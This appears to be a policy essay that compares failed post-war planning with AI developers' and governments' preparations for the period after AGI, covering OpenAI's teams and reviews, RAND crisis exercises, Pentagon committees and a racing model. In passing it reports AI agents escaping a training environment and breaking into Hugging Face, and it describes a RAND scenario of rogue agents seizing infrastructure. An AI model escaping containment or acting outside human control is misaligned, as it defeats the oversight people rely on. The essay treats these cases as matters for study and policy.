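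### Libya and Iran compared

| Test | Libya, 2011 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Planning began during the seven-month war | Months or years for the strikes; debate about Khamenei's death from January |
| Planning owner | None; Obama relied on Europe | None known; the State Department's top Middle East post was vacant |
| Resources | One corps member in the country in January 2012 | Stabilization bureau and USAID dismantled the year before |
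| Testing assumptions | British ministers misjudged the threat and the rebels | Intelligence contradicted hopes of a new government |
| Power to stop or delay | None; the mission grew after Benghazi was safe | No sign of any |

The two wars failed the tests in different ways. In Libya, the leaders were responding to an emergency, which gave them an excuse for starting without a plan but not for continuing without one. In Iran, the attackers chose the date, so Trump could have waited until he had an ambassador in every country within range of Iranian missiles.

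Libya also makes it hard to blame the Iran failure mainly on the 2025 cuts. In early 2011, the United States had a stabilization office, a legal mandate and more than a thousand trained civilians, but it hardly used them. The cuts probably made it harder to evacuate Americans and coordinate with allies. But a larger State Department would have had little influence on a president who ignored much of the advice already available to him.

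None of the American reforms required a president to have a plan for the aftermath before starting a war. They gave the government people, money and procedures, which presidents were free to ignore. The military's orders came closest, because under them planners had to include stabilization in their plans. But the orders could not make the president choose an end state or another department do its share.

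American presidents did become less willing to occupy countries after 2003. Neither Obama nor Trump sent an army to govern the country he attacked, which spared American soldiers years of fighting like those that followed the fall of Baghdad. It also meant that Libyans suffered most of the harm from the bad aftermath in Libya. Obama could leave the planning to others in 2011 partly because there was no American division in Tripoli that needed instructions.

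## AI developers: what they have planned for after they succeed

AI companies choose when to attempt their next milestone, so they cannot cite an emergency as the reason they didn't plan, as Obama could when he began bombing Libya. OpenAI is the best documented, because it publishes a lot about its intentions and reporters follow its reorganizations closely. It has rules that can stop a model it considers unsafe, but it has prepared much less for a model that is safe and does everything the company hoped.

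### Learning by releasing

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that the right decisions on matters such as job losses would depend on the path the technology took, and that most expert predictions had been wrong so far. This made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". OpenAI preferred to release a series of gradually stronger systems, so that people would find out what each one could do and governments could write rules and adapt the economy while the stakes were still low.

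This is a better argument for deferral than Roosevelt's in 1944, because a company can release a weak model and watch what happens, while Roosevelt could not try out the occupation on a small piece of Germany a few years early. Gradual release also helps people prepare, since those who have worked with AI for several years have had some time to adjust.

But the method works only while progress is slow enough to learn from, and OpenAI thought that even a transition that began slowly would probably speed up in its final stages. Developers might then have to slow down together to give society time to adapt, even if they had already worked out how to control their systems. OpenAI did not say who would decide when to slow down, or what society should prepare during the delay. It hoped for "a global conversation" about governance, benefits and access.

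### Teams that did not last

OpenAI assigned the subject to its AGI Readiness team under Miles Brundage, who defined readiness to include governing advanced AI as well as building it safely. The team included a group of economists until shortly before it was closed. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024 and moved its members to other departments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness*. Five months earlier, it had disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to keep far more capable systems safe.

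When Brundage resigned from OpenAI in 2024, as his team closed, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He added that being unready in 2024 was different from being unready when AGI arrived, although he considered the remaining gaps substantial. His assessment is hard to dismiss as a grievance, because he said he was leaving largely for the freedom to publish, and OpenAI had offered to support his later work.

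The economists went to OpenAI's new chief economist. Some of Brundage's other projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that Sam Altman had announced a month earlier and that lasted about sixteen months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that by February 2026 OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees and given its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". According to OpenAI's reply, carried in dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, the team was a support function that had explained the company's mission to staff and the public, and the whole company now did this work. If so, it was closer to a communications office than a planning staff, and its closure matters less than the team's name suggests. But it is hard to tell from outside who took on Brundage's projects next.

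OpenAI disputes reports of another closure. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes the team's job as assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. OpenAI answered that the team still existed, with leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the original story and said only the head of the team had changed. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI replied.

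In both accounts, separate specialists now handle separate dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still make up a team. Even if the Financial Times is right, the group OpenAI lost prepared for disasters rather than planning for what follows the arrival of powerful AI.

Reorganizations are weak evidence of neglect, because the work can continue under another name. They do more damage to accountability. When a question moves to different people every year or two, nobody has it long enough to be held responsible for not answering it.

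### A team with the right question

OpenAI's Strategic Futures team comes closest to planning for what happens after success. Its head, Dean Ball, previously advised the White House on AI. He told Axios (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*) that he would work on the company's policy positions and internal governance. On August 20, 2026, he announced in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) that his small team wanted to work out how to restructure a free society to make room for transformative AI while preserving people's rights and agency.

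Ball observes that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers and police had to be willing to use force, officials had to administer the country, and taxpayers had to earn the money that paid for it all. Autonomous machines could replace the soldiers, software could do much of the administration, and data centers could produce the revenue. Even if no AI system malfunctioned, a government could then rule without the consent of its people, and elections might continue after they had stopped mattering.

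Ball wants a balance in which no company or small group can dominate the rest. He does not think the technology should be spread as widely as possible, because a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would be no better. He thinks people should keep their autonomy even if that means somewhat less security and economic growth. When an AI system endangers bystanders, he wants investigators to be able to trace its action to a responsible person or organization, but he also wants people to be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. He concedes that these principles are in tension with one another.

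This is a serious question about the aftermath, and Ball explains well why it could remain even after every technical problem is fixed. In August he had only a research program. He wrote that the team had "many more questions than we have answers", and that posts on its blog would represent their authors and not the company. The State Department's Future of Iraq Project also gathered able people and produced some good ideas, but its papers assigned no tasks. Ball has one advantage over Tom Warrick because his job covers how OpenAI governs itself, but his superiors would still have to act on what he found.

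He also started late. Two weeks after his post, Greg Brockman told reporters that he thought AGI had arrived.

### Reviews that can stop a model

OpenAI has something close to a readiness gate for safety. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must be in place during development. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, executives can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

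OpenAI tightened its rules in the autumn of 2026. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any of its most advanced reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could continue. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a thorough argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admitted that it could not yet match those industries' rigor. By November 18, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model had to pass one review before employees could use it and another before public release. OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

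These rules led the company to pause training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. Altman and Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Neither the British government in 2003 nor the Trump administration in 2026 had a comparable rule for its war.

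However, the reviews deal with containing a model, testing its alignment (whether it does what people intend) and preventing misuse. A model that could replace most of a country's accountants would pass if it did their work honestly and refused to help criminals. The reviews don't cover who would then have to look after the accountants.

### Economists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has separated the two subjects more clearly. In April 2025 Google (2025) announced *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper on keeping the technology safe, which it described as a starting point for discussion with the rest of the industry. In January 2026 the company advertised for a Chief AGI Economist in London to lead work on how economies could function after AGI. It called the economy one of the "most critical and least understood" questions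 of a post-AGI world, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026).

The position makes one named official responsible for one question about the aftermath, which is more than most of the governments in the historical cases did before their wars. But an economist at an AI lab can only study the problem and publish advice, and tax authorities and labor ministries would have to carry out most of it.

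Anthropic also has links with economists who work on the period after advanced AI. One of them, Anton Korinek, listed the Anthropic Institute among his affiliations when he gave a keynote at the Bank of England in June 2026 on long-term prospects and policy responses. Korinek (2026) said in *Transformative AI* that his views were his own and rested on research at the University of Virginia, so his lecture cannot count as an Anthropic plan, though it does show that the company has access to people who know the subject.

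### Nine companies, none above D+ for existential safety

The best-known comparison of developers, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), has a narrower scope. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published it in July. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Each expert graded six areas against absolute standards, and the institute averaged the grades.

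| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The industry's weakest area was "existential safety", which means preventing AI from causing a catastrophe across all of humanity. Reviewers considered Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests, Google DeepMind's promises to monitor its models, Meta's provisions on loss of control, and OpenAI's call for international institutions that could slow development. They judged these efforts "entirely inadequate". They also doubted methods based on examining a model's internal workings or written reasoning, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

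Seven experts found the companies' plans for keeping advanced AI under control very poor. Their grades don't prove that the companies have no plan for AGI, though people sometimes cite them that way. Control is only part of planning for the aftermath, and a company's grade doesn't show how well it has prepared for other effects, such as unemployment. Of the efforts the reviewers considered, OpenAI's call for new institutions is the most relevant to life after AGI.

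The grades also warrant caution because they are matters of judgment, several panelists campaign for stronger regulation, and the evidence ends on June 3, before OpenAI's September pause and its new reviews. Still, the panel's remarks on authority are useful because anyone can check them against the companies' own rules. The panel advised OpenAI to remove executives' power to overrule the safety group. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers, in some cases making the promise depend on what competitors did.

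### Rehearsing for a revolt

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies appear to have held day-after exercises. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that they were privately working through how the public and politicians would turn on the industry after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

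The "day after" in these exercises is therefore the day after a disaster, and mainly the political backlash to it. According to Curi, the planners look for worst cases, but most of the effort goes into educating members of Congress. Executives believe regulation cannot pass now, and they want to influence the laws that legislators will turn to after the first catastrophe. They expect Democrats to try to shut down AI quickly but to struggle, partly because the economy depends on building data centers and because nobody can recall the many downloadable models.

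Some of this is worth doing, because legislators who have to write a law within days of a blackout will write a better one if somebody has already explained the technology to them. But the companies have an obvious interest in what the law says, and protecting an industry from public anger is a different task from restoring the water supply.

OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's range may include success, so the Axios report does not prove that nobody has rehearsed it. The report shows that these companies know how to run such exercises and can get senior people to attend. An exercise on success would open differently. For example, the executives might learn that their newest model can do most office work cheaply and has passed every safety review, and that a finance minister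 has called to ask what to expect by spring.

### Who should be in control afterward

Planners need to know what outcome they are aiming for, and in November 2026 the heads of the leading companies argued publicly about the most basic part of it, who should be in control. Early that month, Altman warned against surrendering decisions to advanced AI, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026). On November 18 he told the New York Times that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea". He said Brockman agreed, but that they differed on the risks and safeguards (interview summarized in EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026)).

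A week later, Axios's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored giving up human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that having AI govern society was very different from having it complete a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

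On November 30 Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which gives human control both as the reason to keep building AI and as the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI proposed measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They wrote that society should decide how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence.

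The quarrel suggests that the developers have not agreed on what human control would consist of. It does not show that OpenAI wants people in charge and Anthropic wants machines in charge, because Axios described the opinions of some employees, and Amodei rejects the position it attributed to his company. A judge remains in control when consulting an AI system and, formally, even when signing whatever the system drafts. Amodei's distinction works for driving a car but is less helpful for a system that allocates hospital beds, where thousands of small tasks can add up to a policy that no official chose.

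The Allies entered Germany with a similarly thin agreement, which did not tell officers whether to reopen the factories.

### How the developers do on the five tests

OpenAI had a reasonable amount of time, about three years, between its 2023 statement and Brockman's announcement. The US Army had roughly as long between opening its school for occupation officers and the German surrender, and used it to train people for a defined job. OpenAI set up and closed teams during its three years, and the 2023 question of how to govern such systems was still open at the end of November 2026.

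Jain is a credible owner of the company's safety planning, although executives can overrule the advice they receive. It is harder to say who owns planning for the aftermath. Ball's role covers the question, the chief economist's covers part of it, and Achiam's title suggests he should be involved. None of them is known to have the authority to make the rest of the company act, and none could compel a government to.

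AI developers appear to devote few resources to this planning. Mission Alignment had seven people at a company that already employed about 1,700 in late 2024, and Ball calls his own team small. A few people can write a good plan, as David Lilienthal's five consultants did for the atomic bomb in two months. But the consultants were writing for a government that could in principle have carried out their plan, whereas Ball's team works inside a private company and is asking how to redesign a free society.

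OpenAI has shown that it will revise its safety assumptions when events contradict them, as it did after the September escape. Its main assumption about the period after powerful AI arrives is that society can adapt as stronger systems are released, but no comparable test of this assumption has come to light. The best reason to doubt it is OpenAI's own prediction in 2023 that the final stage of AI development would be fast.

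The safety reviews can delay a model, but no developer appears to have a rule that would hold back a safe model until governments had prepared for its effects. OpenAI came close to this idea when it wrote that a slowdown might be needed for society's sake. However, a company that waited alone could lose its place to a rival.

Developers can make a strong case that much of this is not their job. Ball writes that no single company, industry or country can answer these questions alone. Voters did not choose OpenAI to redesign the tax system, and if it tried, it would be taking the kind of power he warns against. This justifies leaving the decisions to elected governments, but not withholding the information they need. Developers could tell officials which jobs the next models are likely to affect, and when, without making decisions for them. Tommy Franks also left planning for the day after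 to Washington, where officials were relying on him.

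## Governments: exercises, committees and plans for advanced AI

Elected governments need their own plans if they are to make the big decisions about life after AGI. In 2025 and 2026 the US government set up a Pentagon committee on AGI, a White House task force and an arrangement for examining new models before their release. These deal mostly with attacks, accidents and military use. Researchers outside government have run exercises in which current and former officials rehearse AI crises, and the participants often found that the plans they wanted did not exist.

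### Two hours as the National Security Council

The best-documented day-after exercises for AI come from RAND, whose researchers had earlier studied the planning for Iraq. Rich Girven, a member of the team, wrote in October 2025 that it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year, which took more than 1,400 player hours. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

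A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of department heads who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each player speaks for a department's interests but does not have to imitate the person who runs it. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and known weaknesses are much as they are today.

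In the first turn, an expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss the options their imaginary staffs have prepared and recommend something to the president. In the second turn, the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. The facilitator then asks them to reconsider their first advice. In some sessions, players also work out what somebody should have done before the crisis. RAND's analysts compare the notes from several runs and list the judgments the discussion depended on, the capabilities players lacked and the "playbooks" (ready-made plans) they wanted.

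Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) justify the method in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* by arguing that AGI's effects could be so large, and are so hard to predict, that the government probably can't deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they say the government should build tools and write contingency plans now, even if it has to leave many decisions until later.

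### A cyberattack by nobody in particular

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, for reasons nobody understands.

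Players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had escaped, they needed China's help to lock down networks before it spread. The United States could hardly do both, so players wanted a much faster way to trace such attacks. They also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centers.

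In every run, players wanted to shut down the infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They also did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Their ideas for attacking the agents ranged from cutting off a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks everyone planned to use to coordinate the response.

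The players said that most of what they needed had to be in place before the attack. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI, and a plan for finding and switching off compromised machines. Many noted that the people who understand AI best work for private companies, so the government might need a way to borrow them quickly. According to Smith and colleagues, players thought the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the means to carry it out.

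Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

### A company that says it has AGI, and a virus

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of another scenario, set closer to the arrival of powerful AI. US intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

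Players stressed that the government needed the capacity to judge technical claims like these, and an agreed way to work with the companies that make them. Many favored more investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players disagreed mainly about how much it would be worth to reach AGI first. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players' estimates of how much time was left depended on what they meant by AGI. Henry Stimson's Interim Committee had much the same argument in 1945 about the American lead in atomic weapons.

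Part of this scenario more or less happened when Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived, and people outside OpenAI had no agreed way to check his claim.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's largest published set of runs, ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players' advice depended partly on whether they thought AI merely helps people who could already make such weapons or changes the threat altogether. They also weighed restricting AI models against going after particular dangerous groups. They most wanted better disease surveillance and early warning. These would also help against natural epidemics, and a government could pay for them without first settling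 how much AI changes the threat.

### How much weight the exercises can bear

RAND chose the players, partly on recommendations from other invitees and its own experts. In Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials, and the mix of players varied widely.

| Robot Insurgency run | Current or former officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
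| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

Nine of the analysts in the third run were junior, so its discussion may be a poor guide to how a real cabinet would behave. But the fourth group, made up entirely of current and former officials, also wanted a way to shut down particular machines, so that finding does not depend on the participants being researchers.

RAND did not compare the players with a control group, such as similar officials who had read a memo on the same subject, so the exercises can't show whether playing leads to better decisions. The scenario also strongly influences the answers. People who hear that rogue software has infected the world's robots will naturally ask how to turn robots off. The exercises are good evidence that experienced people can't find certain tools when they look for them, but they don't show how likely the crisis is.

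A more basic limit for aftermath planning is that these three scenarios are about emergencies. Even in Two Moonshots, which begins with a success, the players decide what to do in the next few weeks, not how people will earn a living ten years later. Girven mentions that other RAND scenarios involve economic disruption, but the Principals Committee is the wrong group to handle much of it. Congress writes the tax laws, and judges and state governors would also have a say in any lasting settlement.

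RAND started its series on its own initiative, but the Canadian government was directly involved in setting up an exercise. In spring 2025 the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and the cabinet, hosted a full day of scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. According to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the participants came from government, universities and business, and the government's foresight unit supplied facilitators for two of the discussion groups. An office close to the prime minister is better placed than RAND to follow up on the findings, although co-hosting an exercise does not oblige it to.

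### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress has used the annual defense act to order the Pentagon to consider AGI. The act is one of the few bills that Congress has to pass every year, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, so legislators attach many other measures to it. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, has nearly two dozen provisions on AI. One of them, section 1535, required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026.

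The Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee together. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the Pentagon's heads of purchasing, research, intelligence and finance. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) defines the committee's subject as AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including AGI. The committee must forecast how the technology might develop, study what adversaries might do with it and work out defenses. It must also write a policy for the Pentagon's own use of such systems and estimate the people and money required.

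The committee must propose safeguards that keep "appropriate human decision making" as far as practical, and consider how people could override an AI system. This duty touches on the question Dean Ball raised at OpenAI about rulers who no longer need soldiers' cooperation. But the safeguards are meant to keep commanders in control of machines, while Ball is worried about what keeps commanders, and the politicians above them, answerable to everyone else.

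The committee must meet at least once every three months. If the Pentagon set it up on time, it should have met at least twice by December 2026, but there seems to be no public report of a meeting. This is weak evidence that it hasn't met, since section 1535 does not require the Pentagon to announce meetings. The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and must publish the unclassified part, which should give firmer evidence of whether the committee has met.

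### Three posts out of ten

The Pentagon's record with the AI it already has gives some reason for doubt. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examines how the Pentagon applies its own principles for using AI safely and lawfully. The Pentagon calls this work "Responsible AI" and in 2022 divided it into 64 efforts, which its chief digital and AI office oversees. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled three of its ten authorized positions for the work as of February 2026.

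The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the auditors' report, officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that during those months they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendations that the office settle the council's membership duties and how often it meets, and address the staff shortage.

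All of this concerns AI systems already in use, so it is not aftermath planning. The Pentagon counted 378 applications of such systems in February, and the staffing figure is ten months old. The case is still relevant because the Pentagon left most of the posts empty even though it had principles, a plan and a responsible office. Meanwhile, in January 2026, the secretary of defense issued an AI strategy that, according to GAO, put speed first and called for a "wartime footing". In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office but kept its mission the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

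### Early access and a task force

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to strengthen the government's oversight of advanced AI, mainly for cybersecurity. It asks developers to let the government examine new models about a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). This partly gives the players in Two Moonshots what they wanted, because officials can test a company's claims themselves.

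The order describes the framework as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has licensing in practice. Outsiders can't easily judge how the framework works. In November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

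In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It is supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups as well as AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its job includes implementing an Accord on Super Intelligence alongside six leading developers. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, as Daws (2026) explains in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

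The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It immediately ordered a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other dual-use applications; and the control of models and accountability for them. The task force also told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

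These are sensible subjects, especially a few months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They closely match RAND's crisis scenarios, which are also mostly about things going wrong.

### Britain's proposed compact

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

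A committee chaired by the prime minister has more authority than the three ministers who shared responsibility for postwar Iraq in 2003. But David Cameron had such a committee, the new National Security Council, when he took Britain into Libya, and it did not produce a plan for the aftermath.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British law on AI, although a parliamentary committee had called for a law in September. This order is defensible because the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, and a British law alone would have limited influence over them. But international negotiations can fail. The United States had a domestic atomic energy law within a year of Japan's surrender, while the international talks on controlling the atomic bomb failed.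 If Britain waits for an international agreement and the negotiations stall, it could end up with neither an agreement nor a law of its own.

### Jobs, taxes and constitutions

None of these initiatives is clearly meant to produce a plan for work, public revenue or the constitution after AGI. The science advisers' three subjects leave out unemployment and taxes, and the Pentagon's committee has no reason to study them. A US plan would have to include, for instance, a possible replacement for payroll taxes if companies needed far fewer employees, and a way to prevent a president from using AI agents to do things that human officials would refuse.

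The Trump administration's plans for workers have gone as far as training. In March 2026 it proposed a national framework for AI legislation whose topics include "building an AI-ready workforce", according to *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026). Preparing people to work alongside AI is useful if most of them still have jobs that need doing, but it would do little for people whose work AI can do more cheaply on its own.

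Finance and labor ministries, in the United States or elsewhere, may have done more on their own. Some proposals come from outside government. In December 2026, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, published *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the final report of a task force it ran with Nvidia. The report proposes policies to support workers through possible disruption. Nvidia has an obvious interest in showing that the disruption is manageable, and the government does not have to adopt any of the proposals. In Europe, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) called for a preparedness plan in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*. They thought AGI might plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

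### Whether governments are ready in time

If Brockman is right about when AGI will arrive, the Pentagon's first report will come almost five months too late. If Negele and colleagues' range is closer, governments have enough time, but the Pentagon's committee will not be able to use it because its legal authority expires at the end of 2027. Either way, the White House task force can write something serious in 120 days, since David Lilienthal's consultants needed only about half as long.

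The United States has people in charge of parts of the problem. The Pentagon committee's leaders can probably get the armed services to carry out their decisions. Clayton has the president's backing, but he also runs the intelligence community, and there is no sign that he can order the Treasury or the Labor Department to prepare. In Britain, Burnham could give such orders himself. Nobody is known to be responsible for planning for AI that works well and puts millions of people out of work.

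Little is public about the staff or money behind these efforts, so their resources are hard to compare. Section 1535 gives the steering committee no budget or staff of its own. The committee relies on some of the busiest people in the Pentagon, who would presumably delegate most of the work. Delegated work can fall far behind, as it has with the ten posts, only three of which have been filled.

RAND has gone further than the governments in testing assumptions, and its players exposed several gaps. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* concludes that governments must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. But after four runs of Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues proposed more exercises as the next steps and named no agency that had agreed to write any of the missing plans. Jay Garner's rehearsal for Iraq also exposed the biggest gap while there was still time to fix it.

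The US government has some power to delay a model, as Anthropic found in June, but it has not tied this power to any preparations for how a working model would affect the rest of society. A month of early access may be enough to find out whether a model can break into a power grid. If officials learned that it could do the work of most accountants, a month would be too little time to plan a response.

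## Incentives and bureaucracy as explanations

Competition is the simplest explanation of neglect. A government that wanted more than a month to prepare for a powerful new model would have to ask the developer to wait, and a developer that waited alone could lose to a rival. All the developers might be better off preparing, but none wants to be the one that slows down. This explanation fits AI companies better than the recent wars, since the United States was not racing anyone to invade Iraq. In those wars the incentives were mostly political, and some of the neglect came from the way governments divide up their work.

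### Two rivals with a hundred points each

Suppose two rivals each have 100 points to divide between speed and preparation for the aftermath, beyond the minimum needed to reach the milestone. A rival's chance of winning is its share of the total spent on speed, so 60 points against 40 gives a 60 percent chance. The winner receives a prize of 80, plus one for every point it put into preparation, because a prepared winner gets more out of winning. The loser receives nothing.

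Each rival's best choice is to put 60 points into speed and 40 into preparation. Suppose both have done this and one considers moving another point into speed. Its chance of winning would rise by about 1/240. Winning is worth 120 (the prize of 80 plus the 40 from preparation), so the move gains it half a point on average. It also loses a point of preparation that it had a one-in-two chance of enjoying, an average loss of half a point. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither rival has a reason to change. By the same reasoning, for a prize of V, each side puts (V + 100)/3 points into speed, up to the limit of 100.

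If the two rivals could choose together, they would put no points into speed, because speed only decides which of them wins. If both put all their points into preparation and a coin toss decided the winner, each could expect 90 instead of 60. But if one rival then moved a single point into speed, that rival would be certain to win and would collect 179.

Preparation may also benefit the loser, who has to live in the same world afterward. If the loser benefits from the winner's preparation as much as the winner does, losing to a well-prepared rival is less bad, and the two compete only for the prize itself. Each spends V/2 on speed, or 40 points when the prize is 80. This is better, but each rival still ignores what its preparation is worth to the other and to everyone outside the race.

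| Prize | Who gains from the winner's preparation | Each spends on speed | Each spends on preparation | Each can expect | Each could expect if both only prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Winner only | 60 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| 80 | Both | 40 | 60 | 100 | 140 |
| 140 | Winner only | 80 | 20 | 80 | 120 |
| 140 | Both | 70 | 30 | 100 | 170 |
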